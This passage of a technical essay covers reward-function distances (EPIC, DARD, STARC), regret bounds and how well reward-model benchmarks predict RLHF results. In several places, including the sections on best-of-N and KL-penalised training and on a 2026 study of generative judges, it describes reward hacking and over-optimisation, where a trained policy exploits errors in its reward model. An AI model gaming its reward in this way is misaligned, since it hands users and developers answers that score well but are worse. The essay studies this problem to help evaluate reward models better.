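DARD doesn't completely remove the influence of impossible transitions. *STARC* gives the example of three states that follow each other in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, so all policies are equally good. Two rewards that are zero on every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones still have a positive DARD distance. DARD also has no proven bound on regret.

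### STARC

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances with three steps: canonicalise, divide by a norm, and measure. A norm is a measure of size, such as the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. STARC's canonicalising step has to remove S′-redistribution as well as shaping. One formula that does so is Value-Adjusted Levelling, or VAL:

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)].

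The evaluator draws S′ from the environment's dynamics, and V(s) is the expected return from s under some fixed policy, such as pressing buttons at random. The formula averages only over next states that actually occur, so impossible transitions don't affect the result. A reward that is zero after this step treats all policies as equal, and it stays at zero because normalizing it would mean dividing by zero.

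In the robot's world, VAL with random presses gives the same canonical values as the table. If we count each combination of room and button once, the kitchen reward has an L2 norm of 1 and the disguised reward has an L2 norm of 10. Dividing each by its norm makes them identical, so the distance between them is 0. The distance between the trip reward and the kitchen reward is 1.05, twice the EPIC distance between them.

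STARC and EPIC can also disagree completely. Suppose we give the kitchen reward and its negative the same large values on the four impossible transitions, 100 when the robot presses Stay and moves, and −100 when it presses Go and doesn't. These transitions never occur, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite order. The STARC distance between them is 2, the largest possible, but EPIC with equal weight on all eight transitions gives a correlation of 0.9999 and a distance of 0.006. As with εR and −εR, the correlation is high because the large term the rewards share outweighs the part where they differ.

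In this case an evaluator could fix EPIC by taking the correlation over possible transitions only, which *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* allows. However, *STARC* notes that using different distributions in the two steps breaks some of the theoretical results. EPIC's answer also makes some sense, because if someone moved the robot to a building where its buttons often failed, the two rewards would agree about nearly everything that mattered there.

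### What the distances guarantee

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that, for finite sets of states and actions, the regret under R of following the policy that is optimal for another reward R̂ is at most

16K‖R‖₂ / (1 − γ) × (EPIC distance between R and R̂).

‖R‖₂ is the size of R, and K depends on how well the coverage distribution covers the transitions that the two optimal policies make. If these policies often make a transition that the coverage distribution rarely produces, K is large and the bound is weak. With uniform coverage, K need not exceed the number of states squared times the number of actions. The bound holds for any dynamics, provided coverage is adequate.

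*STARC* argues that this bounds the wrong quantity. It measures a loss relative to the most that a policy could lose, max J − min J, which can be tiny even when ‖R‖₂ is huge, as in the opposed pair above. There, K is 8 and the root mean square of each reward over the eight transitions is about 71, so EPIC's bound on the regret is about 111. The robot can never lose more than 2, so the bound is true but gives no information.

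*STARC* instead calls a distance d sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

This covers any change of policy that doesn't lower the expected return under R₂, including a small improvement by an optimiser that never gets near the best policy. A distance is complete if there is also a constant L > 0 for which some change of this kind lowers J₁ by at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂). (The full definition adds a condition for rewards that give every policy the same expected return.) A small value of a sound distance therefore rules out large losses in J₁, and a large value of a complete distance means that a large loss is possible.

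All STARC distances are sound and complete. The proof of soundness extends the earlier bound of 2e for a single choice to many steps. Errors of at most e per transition change a policy's return by at most e/(1 − γ), so the regret is at most 2e/(1 − γ). *STARC* applies this bound to the standardised rewards and then converts the result back to the original scale.

EPIC is neither sound nor complete by these definitions. To show that it isn't complete, *STARC* gives two reward functions that are nonzero only for one action in one state. The first gives a reward of 1 if the action leads to one state and a small positive reward if it leads to another, and the second swaps these amounts. Under any dynamics, both give that action a positive average reward and everything else zero, so both rank policies by how much they use it, but their EPIC distance is above zero.

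STARC is essentially the only answer, because any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Let w be the worst-case regret, meaning the largest share of R₁'s total range that can be lost by a change of policy that does not lower expected reward under R₂. If d₁ is complete, L₁d₁ ≤ w. If d₂ is sound, w ≤ U₂d₂. Together these give d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂, and swapping the two distances gives a bound in the other direction. The constants depend on the environment and may be large, and two such distances can still disagree about which of two learned rewards is closer to the true one.

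### The experiments

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* first tested EPIC on hand-written rewards. In a task where an agent accelerates left or right along a line, EPIC gave distances below 0.001 between equivalent rewards. The Pearson distance between whole-episode returns was 0.56 for an equivalent pair because it mishandled random starting states. A third method, which searches for the closest equivalent version of a reward, gave 0.58 for the same kind of pair because of approximation error. Its comparisons took 31 hours to compute, while a rough version of EPIC took 17 seconds.

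A small grid world showed why comparing trained policies isn't enough. Two rewards had the same optimal policy when every move worked as intended, but their EPIC distance was 0.27. One of them had a heavy penalty beside the optimal path, so if the agent could slip, the best policy for that reward took a longer, safer route.

The main test used a simulated maze, where a point has to get round a wall to a goal. The researchers learned rewards in four ways from artificial data generated with the true reward. They measured each learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward, using transitions from random play, expert play or a mixture. They then trained new policies on each learned reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. Returns are scored by the true reward and averaged over nine training runs. Returns closer to zero are better. AIRL, adversarial inverse reinforcement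 learning, infers a reward from demonstrations.

| Reward used for training | Distance, random play | Distance, expert play | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
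| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

EPIC separated the good rewards from the bad ones under all three kinds of play, and the separation held in the maze with the wall moved. But EPIC is unreliable for fine distinctions. In the changed maze, the reward learned from comparisons gave a better return than the regression reward, though it was about twice as far from the true reward. EPIC also failed on a reward built to be wrong only near a rarely visited spot. That reward was 0.017 from the true one under random play, but the policies trained on it were as bad as AIRL's.

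*STARC* ran a much larger comparison in 192 randomly generated environments, each with 32 states and 4 actions. For each environment, the researchers generated 16 pairs of rewards and moved from one reward to the other in 16 steps, which gave 49,152 comparisons, some between very similar rewards. They tested 223 measures, including different norms, and calculated each one's correlation with regret. They defined regret as the return lost under one reward by following the optimal policy for the other, as a share of the range of possible returns, averaged over both directions. The measures below all use the L2 norm.

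| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Raw distance | 0.304 |
| Raw rewards, divided by their norm | 0.618 |
| VAL, without dividing by the norm | 0.146 |
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL | 0.856 |

Canonicalising without dividing by the norm was worse than doing neither, so STARC's gain comes from combining the two. The choice of norm mattered about as much as the choice of method. Versions of STARC with VAL ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, although they are all equivalent in theory, and a version of DARD with other norms reached 0.861. The best measure, at 0.876, removed shaping but not S′-redistribution, so it wasn't strictly a STARC distance.

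The set-up probably favoured methods that use the dynamics. Rewards were random on all transitions, but each action had a real chance of leading to only about five of the 32 states. EPIC's result therefore depended mostly on transitions that hardly ever happened. I would expect a smaller gap in an environment where most transitions are plausible.

The distances are also hard to estimate in larger environments. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, the estimated distances from the true reward were 0.90 for a shaped version of it, 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the true reward's negative. The order is right, but the exact distances for the shaped version and the negative are 0 and 2. *STARC* attributes the error to noise that accumulates when summing absolute values, and considers it no great problem for ranking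 rewards. But it prevents an evaluator from recognising equivalent rewards by their estimated distance, and recognising them was much of the reason for canonicalising.

### Which environment?

The main objection to STARC is that it depends on the dynamics, which are often unknown. According to *STARC*, VAL needs only samples of what happens after each action, which are available wherever reinforcement learning is possible. If the deployment environment differs from the training environment, the evaluator can use samples from deployment.

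That answers the practical worry when deployment is known in advance. It doesn't help someone who wants to approve a reward for environments nobody has seen yet, which is what EPIC was designed for. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* points out that no distance can put a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments, because in some environments actions have no effect and regret is always zero. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment. That restriction is worth accepting for a robot in one factory. But if a reward is meant to represent a person's values wherever the system ends up, EPIC's narrower idea of equivalence seems safer, since a transition that is impossible today may matter later.

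Later work still starts from these three methods. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for offline evaluation where a dataset contains the true rewards, because they don't require training a policy. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) covers cases where the evaluator has only a few of the possible transitions. It shows that canonicalising a shaped reward with EPIC can leave a remainder, γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)], if current and next states have different distributions. Pearson correlation removes this remainder because it is the same for every transition. With sparse data, however, the averages for different states may be computed from different samples, so the remainder may differ between transitions.

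### Scores for answers to prompts

The same reasoning applies to a chat assistant that gives one answer to each prompt. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the task ends after one step. Potential shaping then means adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt, and the constant can differ between prompts. Comparisons reveal only differences in value, so training data made up of pairs of answers to the same prompt don't determine these constants for a reward model.

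Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt can make the correlation between two sets of scores misleading. Suppose a person values two answers to one prompt at 0.2 and 0.4, and two answers to another prompt at 0.6 and 0.8. A reward model scores them 0.7, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3. The model has only added 0.5 to the person's values for the first prompt and subtracted 0.5 for the second, but the correlation over the four answers is −0.71, which suggests that it has the person's preferences nearly backwards. After subtracting each prompt's average, the two sets of scores are identical and the correlation is 1.

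Rescaling each prompt separately, however, can change how the model ranks assistants. If the model doubled the difference between the answers to the first prompt only, it would still pick the better answer to each. But it would rate an assistant that does well on the first prompt and badly on the second above one that does the reverse, while the person would rate them equally.

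## Does a small average error make a model safe to optimise?

A small average error guarantees little about the results of choosing by score, because choosing changes which inputs occur. Suppose an assistant could give any of 1,000 answers to a question, and the evaluation distribution makes them equally likely. The learned predictor f matches the person's values h exactly on 999 of them, and the best of these is worth 0.9. The remaining answer is worthless (h = 0), but f scores it 1. The expected absolute difference between f and h is 0.001, yet an assistant that always gives the top-scored answer will give the worthless one, which is 0.9 worse than the best answer.

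Pairwise accuracy looks just as good. If the other 999 answers are all worth more than zero, f orders 99.8% of pairs correctly. Testing more answers helps only slowly. An evaluator who draws 500 at random has a 61% chance of missing the bad one.

### Two bounds on regret

For a single question, a policy is a probability distribution over answers. Let J_h(π) be the average true value of the answers that policy π gives, and J_f(π) their average score. Among the policies under consideration, let π* be the best by true value and π_f the best by score. The regret is

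J_h(π*) − J_h(π_f) = [J_h(π*) − J_f(π*)] + [J_f(π*) − J_f(π_f)] + [J_f(π_f) − J_h(π_f)].

The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy has a higher average score than π_f. The other two brackets are the amount by which f underrates the best policy and the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. If no error exceeds e, each is at most e, so the earlier bound of 2e also holds for policies that mix answers.

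To get a bound from the average error ε, one needs to know how far a policy can move away from the evaluation distribution D. Suppose no policy under consideration makes any input more than C times as likely as D does, so π(x) ≤ C × D(x). Then

Σ π(x)|f(x) − h(x)| ≤ C × Σ D(x)|f(x) − h(x)| = Cε,

and regret is at most 2Cε.

In the example, always giving one answer raises its probability from 1/1,000 to 1, so C is 1,000 and the bound is 2, which is useless because nobody can lose more than 0.9. If the assistant can give each answer at most 1% of the time, C is 10 and the bound is 0.02, while the actual loss is at most 0.009. If D gives zero probability to something the policy might produce, no finite C exists and the average error gives no guarantee about the loss. The factor K in EPIC's regret bound plays the same role as C, and STARC's bound includes this factor in its constant U.

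### Why stronger optimisation weakens the guarantee

In best-of-N sampling, C is at most N, because an answer can win only if it is among the N draws, and the chance of that is at most N times its chance in a single draw. The table applies this to the 1,000 answers. The loss is relative to picking the answer with the highest true value from the same N draws.

| Answers drawn (N) | Chance that the bad answer is among them | Largest possible expected loss | Bound, 2Nε |
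|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.009 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.086 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.57 | 2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.90 | 20 |

The predictor and its average error are the same in every row. Only the amount of searching changes.

Reinforcement learning can go further than sampling, because it raises the probability of high-scoring answers again and again. Developers usually restrain it by penalising departure from a reference model, which is the language model as it was before this stage of training. The training objective, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write it, is

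average score − λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average of ln(π(x)/π_ref(x)) over the answers the new policy gives. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(f(x)/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If scores run from 0 to 1, C is therefore at most exp(1/λ), which is 7.4 for λ = 0.5 and 148 for λ = 0.2. Suppose the 999 ordinary answers have values spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The optimised assistant then gives the worthless answer 2.4% of the time at λ = 0.1, 12% at λ = 0.05 and 87% at λ = 0.02.

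C can be large even when the KL divergence is small. If the reference model gives some answer once in a billion times and the new policy gives it once in a hundred, C is ten million, but the KL divergence is only about 0.15. Best-of-2 sampling has a larger divergence, 0.19, but a C of only 2. A KL limit therefore controls how often a policy gives answers that are very unlikely under the reference model, but not how unlikely they are. That is enough if the worst answer is merely useless, since a 1% chance of it does little harm, but not if the answer could do serious damage.

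When optimisation goes too far, the score keeps rising while the true value levels off and then falls. This pattern, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied in reward models in 2022, is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) shows that it still occurs when the reward models are language models that give their verdict in text. In one comparison, the judges reasoned before answering. The assistant trained against a specially trained judge peaked at 803 on the paper's gold Elo scale, which stands in for true quality, but fell to 501 by step 460. The assistant whose judge had no special training stood at 542 at that step. Which judge produced the better assistant therefore depended on when the assistants' training stopped. When the judges gave only their answer, the assistant with the trained judge stayed ahead throughout, with a peak of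 961 against 476.

### A small error that moves the best policy

In tasks with many steps, a mistake about one state can make an optimiser go there and stay. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives an example with three states. A common state has a reward of 0 and a final goal has a large reward M, but the route between them goes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1. The agent can move on or stay, and leaving the common state takes a long time. The best policy always moves on, while the worst goes to the intermediate state and stays there, receiving −1 at every step.

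Suppose whoever writes the reward function gives the intermediate state a small positive reward, M/20, because it is on the way to something good. This mixes some of the state's value, the reward expected later, into its immediate reward. Let M be 20, and let a round trip take 100 steps in the common state and one in each of the others. A policy of always moving on earns a true average reward of 19/102, or about 0.19 per step. Under the mistaken reward, that policy earns about 0.21 per step, but waiting in the intermediate state earns 1. The optimiser therefore waits, and the true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

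This mistaken reward would score well on most measures. Over the three states, its correlation with the true reward is 0.996. Along the path of the best policy, it is wrong by 2 on one step in 102, so the average error is 0.02. But the policy that waits visits the intermediate state 102 times as often as the best policy does. With C = 102, the bound 2Cε is 4, which is above the actual loss of 1.19.

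Van Roy's notes state a general theorem that, for any minimum degree of mixing, however small, the policy that is optimal for the mixed reward earns −1 if M is large enough and the common state is slow enough to leave. The environment is chosen after the error, to exploit it. So the theorem shows that no degree of mixing is safe in every environment, but not how often a small degree leads to a bad policy in ordinary ones.

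There is at least one real case, from a 2017 experiment in which people compared short clips of play in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, but the agent trained on the resulting reward stalled at the top of the ladder. Van Roy attributes this to the usual way of fitting such rewards, which treats each choice as depending only on the rewards inside the clip, although people also favour clips that end in a promising position. One proposed remedy adds the value of the final position to each clip's score and learns rewards and values together.

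### Which inputs should the average cover?

Uniform sampling gives every possible input the same weight. In an online discussion of reward distances, a commenter called this a weird choice and argued that two utility functions are close only if they give similar expected utilities under the true distribution of what will happen. A defender of uniform sampling replied that realistic distributions visit only a few states and actions, so agreement across all states and actions is evidence of how well a reward generalises. That reply is somewhat persuasive for a small grid world but hardly at all for text, where nearly all strings are gibberish and a uniform average would mostly measure how f scores them.

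The data used to train f are the convenient choice because they already have labels. However, people or older models usually wrote the answers in those data, while during RLHF the reward model scores only what the current language model writes. Razin and colleagues warn that, for this reason, accuracy on a fixed benchmark can be misleading.

An evaluator can instead sample from the assistant that will use the scores. After optimisation, this directly measures the last bracket in the regret formula, the amount by which f overrates the chosen policy. In the 1,000-answer example, one test would reveal an error of 1. The evaluator has to repeat the measurement after every round of training, because each round changes the distribution of answers. Sampling from the assistant can't reveal good answers that f underrates, since the assistant has learned not to give them. To find those, the evaluator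 needs answers from other sources, such as experts or other models.

None of these distributions gives much weight to rare, dangerous inputs. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars, which are often trained to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, small differences in position make up most of the loss. Suppose hazards occur in one moment out of 100,000. If model A's loss is 0.001 lower than model B's on ordinary roads and 10 higher in a hazard, A still has the lower average loss, though it is far more likely to hit something. More test data wouldn't change this, because A's average loss in real use is also lower.

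### Separate requirements, each with its own inputs

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to give up on the single average. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, describes what people want by a collection of requirements. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard theory of learning from samples.) Each requirement has a loss function ℓ, a distribution D of examples and a threshold τ for the acceptable average loss. The aim is to minimise the probability that the model f fails a requirement drawn from a distribution T over the whole collection:

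P[ E ℓ(f, x) > τ ].

A car might have one requirement for ordinary driving and another for avoiding collisions in hazardous situations. The hazard requirement can have a large weight in T no matter how rare hazards are. Once the car drives smoothly enough, extra smoothness adds nothing to T, so it can't make up for failing the hazard requirement.

During training, the model sees only some of the requirements. The evaluator then draws new ones and tests whether success carries over, just as one would hold back test examples in ordinary machine learning. The simplest procedure accepts a model only if it passes every requirement drawn. For losses between 0 and 1, the paper proves that

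n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε requirements, with k = ln 2 / (2γ²) examples each (both rounded up),

are enough to guarantee the following. If the model violates more than a share ε of all requirements by more than γ, it passes the whole test with probability at most δ. The reasoning is short. With k examples, each serious violation has at least an even chance of showing up, so each requirement drawn exposes a bad model with probability at least ε/2, and the chance that none does shrinks exponentially with n. For ε = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the evaluator needs 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in total. A good model can still fail the test by bad luck, particularly if its loss on some requirement is close to the threshold.

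Estimating how much worse a model does on new requirements than on those it trained on takes more examples. For a measure that squares the size of each violation, the number of fresh examples needed grows as 1/ε², and the paper proves that no method can do better in general. Testing every requirement on the same number of examples is less efficient, because noise makes a model exactly at a threshold appear to violate it, and averaging over more requirements doesn't remove that bias. The paper's better estimator tests most requirements on a handful of examples and a few on many, then uses the larger tests to correct the smaller ones.

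The paper's training method repeatedly increases the weight of the requirements that the model fails and trains again. Each time the system runs, it picks one of the resulting models at random. This provably satisfies every training requirement if some model satisfies them all by a margin and ordinary training finds a nearly optimal model for each weighting. Both are strong assumptions for large neural networks. It is still an open question how many requirements a model must train on before it satisfies unseen ones.

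The guarantee also depends on T. If nobody thinks to include a certain kind of harm in T, no amount of sampling from T will find it. Even with a good T, the averaging problem recurs across requirements, because the 1% that the model may fail can include the most important one. The framework still seems better than a single average, because a team has to write down which situations matter and how much failure it will accept in each.

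### Does pairwise accuracy predict the result of training?

Developers mostly judge reward models by their pairwise accuracy on a fixed benchmark. The bounds above give no reason to expect this accuracy to predict how good the trained assistant will be, but it might in practice.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024) tested this in a synthetic setting, where they could measure true value exactly. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped. Each reward model in turn was the "golden" one, standing in for human preferences, and the other nine were imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they measured the copy's accuracy, taking the golden model's rankings as correct. They then optimised a language model against the copy and recorded the gain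 in golden reward as a share of the gain from optimising against the golden model itself. They optimised with best-of-N sampling and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, without a KL penalty.

On 2,733 prompts from RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, reward models' accuracy had a Pearson correlation of 0.75 with the result of best-of-N and 0.64 with the result of PPO. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 57% of the variation in best-of-N results and 41% in PPO results. Reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different results.

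The researchers also varied the test set and the measure. These are rank (Spearman) correlations with the share of the gain achieved.

| What the evaluator measures | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on RewardBench's own pairs | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Accuracy on answers from the model being optimised | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Accuracy with two sampled answers per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy with five sampled answers per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
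| Calibration error with five answers per prompt | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Sampling from the model being optimised didn't consistently help, which is somewhat surprising given the argument for testing on its own answers. The quality of the answers mattered more. The most informative pairs set a top-ranked answer against a middling one for PPO, and a middling answer against a poor one for best-of-N. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises harder and so spends more time among the best answers, where mistakes matter most. This fits the argument about C, since PPO without a penalty can move much further from its starting point than choosing among N samples can. The subject of the prompts also mattered. Accuracy on mathematical prompts correlated at 0.61 with the best-of-N result on those prompts, but at only 0.15 with the PPO result.

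The paper also considers a simple theory in which f is the true value plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. If the noise varies as much as the true value, accuracy is 75%, and each extra point of score brings on average half a point of true value. Under this theory, more optimisation always helps, but the true value rises less than the score. Some of the pairs behaved this way. With another golden model, the true reward fell under nearly all of the copies as optimisation went on, including copies with similar accuracy. Their errors can't have been independent noise, and the fall couldn't have been predicted from their accuracy.

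All ten reward models share a base model and differ mainly in how many labels the researchers flipped. Reward models from different companies differ in many other ways, so accuracy is probably a worse predictor outside this experiment.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can also fail by scoring answers so similarly that the language model learns too little from them. Suppose a language model gives two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the slope towards the better answer in training is proportional to the difference in scores, so it is 40 times as steep with the second reward model.

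Razin and colleagues make this precise using reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers that the language model currently gives. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the lower bound is ten times higher. Training can be slow even with a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, because it may give nearly equal scores to all the likely answers. In a simplified setting, they construct a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to produce an improvement. They also construct one that puts almost every pair of answers in the wrong order but produces the improvement quickly, because it scores a single very good answer far above all the others.

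Multiplying every score by ten would increase the variance, so the experiments first put all reward models on the same scale. Normalising doesn't help a reward model if most of its range separates answers that the language model rarely gives.

In the main experiment, a larger reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human preferences. The researchers trained five reward models on pairs labelled by ArmoRM, varying the proportions that came from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they wanted to improve, and from UltraFeedback, an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

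| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM, compressed | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They then trained Pythia on each reward three times, with six passes through the prompts each time. The compressed ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned models raised ArmoRM's score, the measure of true reward, more than training on ArmoRM did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback.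 The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with the average of variance and accuracy.

These correlations come from about half a dozen reward models, one of them built to be accurate and slow, and the paper says that accuracy won't always correlate negatively. The advantage of high variance is also limited to short training runs. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. For best-of-N sampling, variance doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

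Since reward variance depends on the answers a language model gives, the best reward model can differ from one language model to another. The paper also proves this, and tests it with four public reward models whose RewardBench scores range from 65.4 to 90.9. Across language models from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families, different reward models produced the largest gains in true reward. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest reward variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in true reward.

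High variance is only useful if the differences in score are real. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) finds that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and that training on such differences can produce bad policies. Pairwise accuracy doesn't detect these false differences if the test contains only pairs with a clear winner. The paper's remedy is to run the reward model several times with random parts of the network switched off and use the results to group answers into a few discrete levels. Training on the levels led to less reward hacking and better policies than training on the original scores.

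### Do benchmarks predict results?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after RLHF. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced that benchmark's successor and tested six reward models that suited the language model and its training prompts. They scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the new benchmark, but the language models trained with PPO using these reward models all scored between 59.5 and 60.4. Reward models built on a different base model, or trained on different kinds of prompts, performed well on the benchmark and in best-of-N sampling but worse in PPO.

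*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved a language model. Accuracy on prompts from the language model's training set predicted that improvement considerably better. The paper concludes that evaluators should use prompts close to those used in training. Wen and colleagues similarly found, using PPO, that accuracy became less predictive as they rewrote more of the test prompts.

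In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same language model separately with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the language model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Their explanation is that RRM-32B more often picked the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a kind reply because it used bullet points. On HelpSteer3, one of the benchmarks, 59% of its correct verdicts rested on bad reasons, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. A language model can learn to supply bullet points without becoming any kinder. Lai and colleagues therefore count a verdict as correct only if the stated reason also matches a reference explanation. This stricter score correlated with the quality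 of the trained language models at between 0.92 and 0.96, while plain accuracy correlated at between 0.22 and 0.38.

That contrast depends heavily on the collapsed run. Without RRM-32B, the paper's six remaining results give correlations of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65 for plain accuracy on the three benchmarks, and 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still does better, but by much less. Six points is also a small sample, and two of them are models that the researchers trained to do well on the stricter score. Another AI model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote most of the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched. Still, an evaluator would most want to foresee the collapse, and plain accuracy did not predict it.

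*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,830 pairs in which one answer meets a particular user's stated criteria and the other deliberately ignores them. Ma and colleagues report that it predicts the results of best-of-N and PPO better than earlier personalised benchmarks do. This may be partly because they grade the resulting answers by the same kind of personal criteria. In the main comparison, the reward models saw only the question and the answers, with no information about the user. The best one reached 75.94% accuracy in its strongest subject area, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that reward models struggle with personal preferences. But without information about the user, a model can do well only where the user's wishes coincide with most people's, or where the rejected answer is also worse in general. Human raters did give the rejected answers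 somewhat lower marks for helpfulness, 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, against 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen ones.

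## What happens when disagreement is averaged over users?

Most of the measures so far compare a model with one person. A deployed model usually serves many people, and each user i has their own preference function hᵢ. If the model gives an answer the same score for every user, and two users value that answer differently, the score must be wrong for at least one of them.

### The average user and the average distance

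An evaluator can average the users' values and then compare the result with the model, or compare the model with each user and then average the gaps. Suppose half the users value an answer at 0, the other half value it at 1, and the model scores it 0.5. The average value is 0.5, so the model's distance to the average user is 0. But the model is off by 0.5 for every user, so its average distance to users is 0.5. Any other score between 0 and 1 would have the same average distance, because moving the score closer to one half of the users moves it away from the other half by the same amount.

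The distance to the average user never exceeds the average distance to users:

|f − mean of hᵢ| ≤ mean of |f − hᵢ|.

The two are equal only if no two users' values lie on opposite sides of the model's score. When users are divided in this way, positive and negative gaps cancel on the left-hand side but add up on the right.

The average user may also have preferences that no actual user has. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the two groups are the same size and have equally strong preferences, the average user is indifferent between the replies, even though every actual user prefers one.

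### A floor that no single model can go below

For squared error, the two ways of averaging differ by an exact amount. Let m be the mean of the users' values for one input. The gap for user i splits into two parts:

f − hᵢ = (f − m) + (m − hᵢ).

Squaring this and averaging over users gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(f − m) times the average of (m − hᵢ). The cross term is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. This leaves

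average of (f − hᵢ)² = (f − m)² + average of (hᵢ − m)².

The average squared disagreement is therefore the squared distance to the average user plus the variance among users. In the example with two equal groups, it is 0 + 0.25. The same identity holds after averaging over the evaluation distribution.

The model affects only the first term. As long as every user gets the same score, no amount of data or training can bring the total below the variance among users. An average squared disagreement of 0.06 is nearly the best possible if that variance is 0.05, but leaves a lot of room for improvement if it is 0.01.

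Other distances have a floor too. For any metric or pseudometric d, the distance between two users can't exceed the distance from one user to the model plus the distance from the model to the other. Averaging this over all pairs of users gives

average of d(f, hᵢ) ≥ ½ × average of d(hᵢ, hⱼ).

If two randomly chosen users are 0.4 apart on average, any model's average distance from users is at least 0.2. This holds for EPIC and STARC distances as well as the absolute difference.

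Disagreement among users limits pairwise accuracy, because a single ranking of two answers can match only the users on one side. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, human annotators agreed with each other on nearly 80% of 300 pairs of answers. Leaving ties aside, the best possible accuracy is then between 80% and 89%. It is 89% if every pair divides people in the same proportion (0.89² + 0.11² is about 0.80), but only 80% if people are unanimous on 60% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest.

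To estimate the floor, an evaluator needs several people's judgements of the same input, and many datasets don't have them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the HH and PRISM datasets have one annotator per prompt, while their own later dataset, Community Alignment, has at least ten for 2,582 of its prompts. Sometimes developers collect several judgements but publish only a summary. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a review of research on disagreement between annotators, notes that the HelpSteer2 dataset originally gave only the mean of five people's scores. Its developers later added the individual scores.

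Even with several judgements per input, some of the measured variance comes from people being inconsistent with themselves. Separating this from real differences between users requires asking the same people to judge the same inputs again.

### Mean or median

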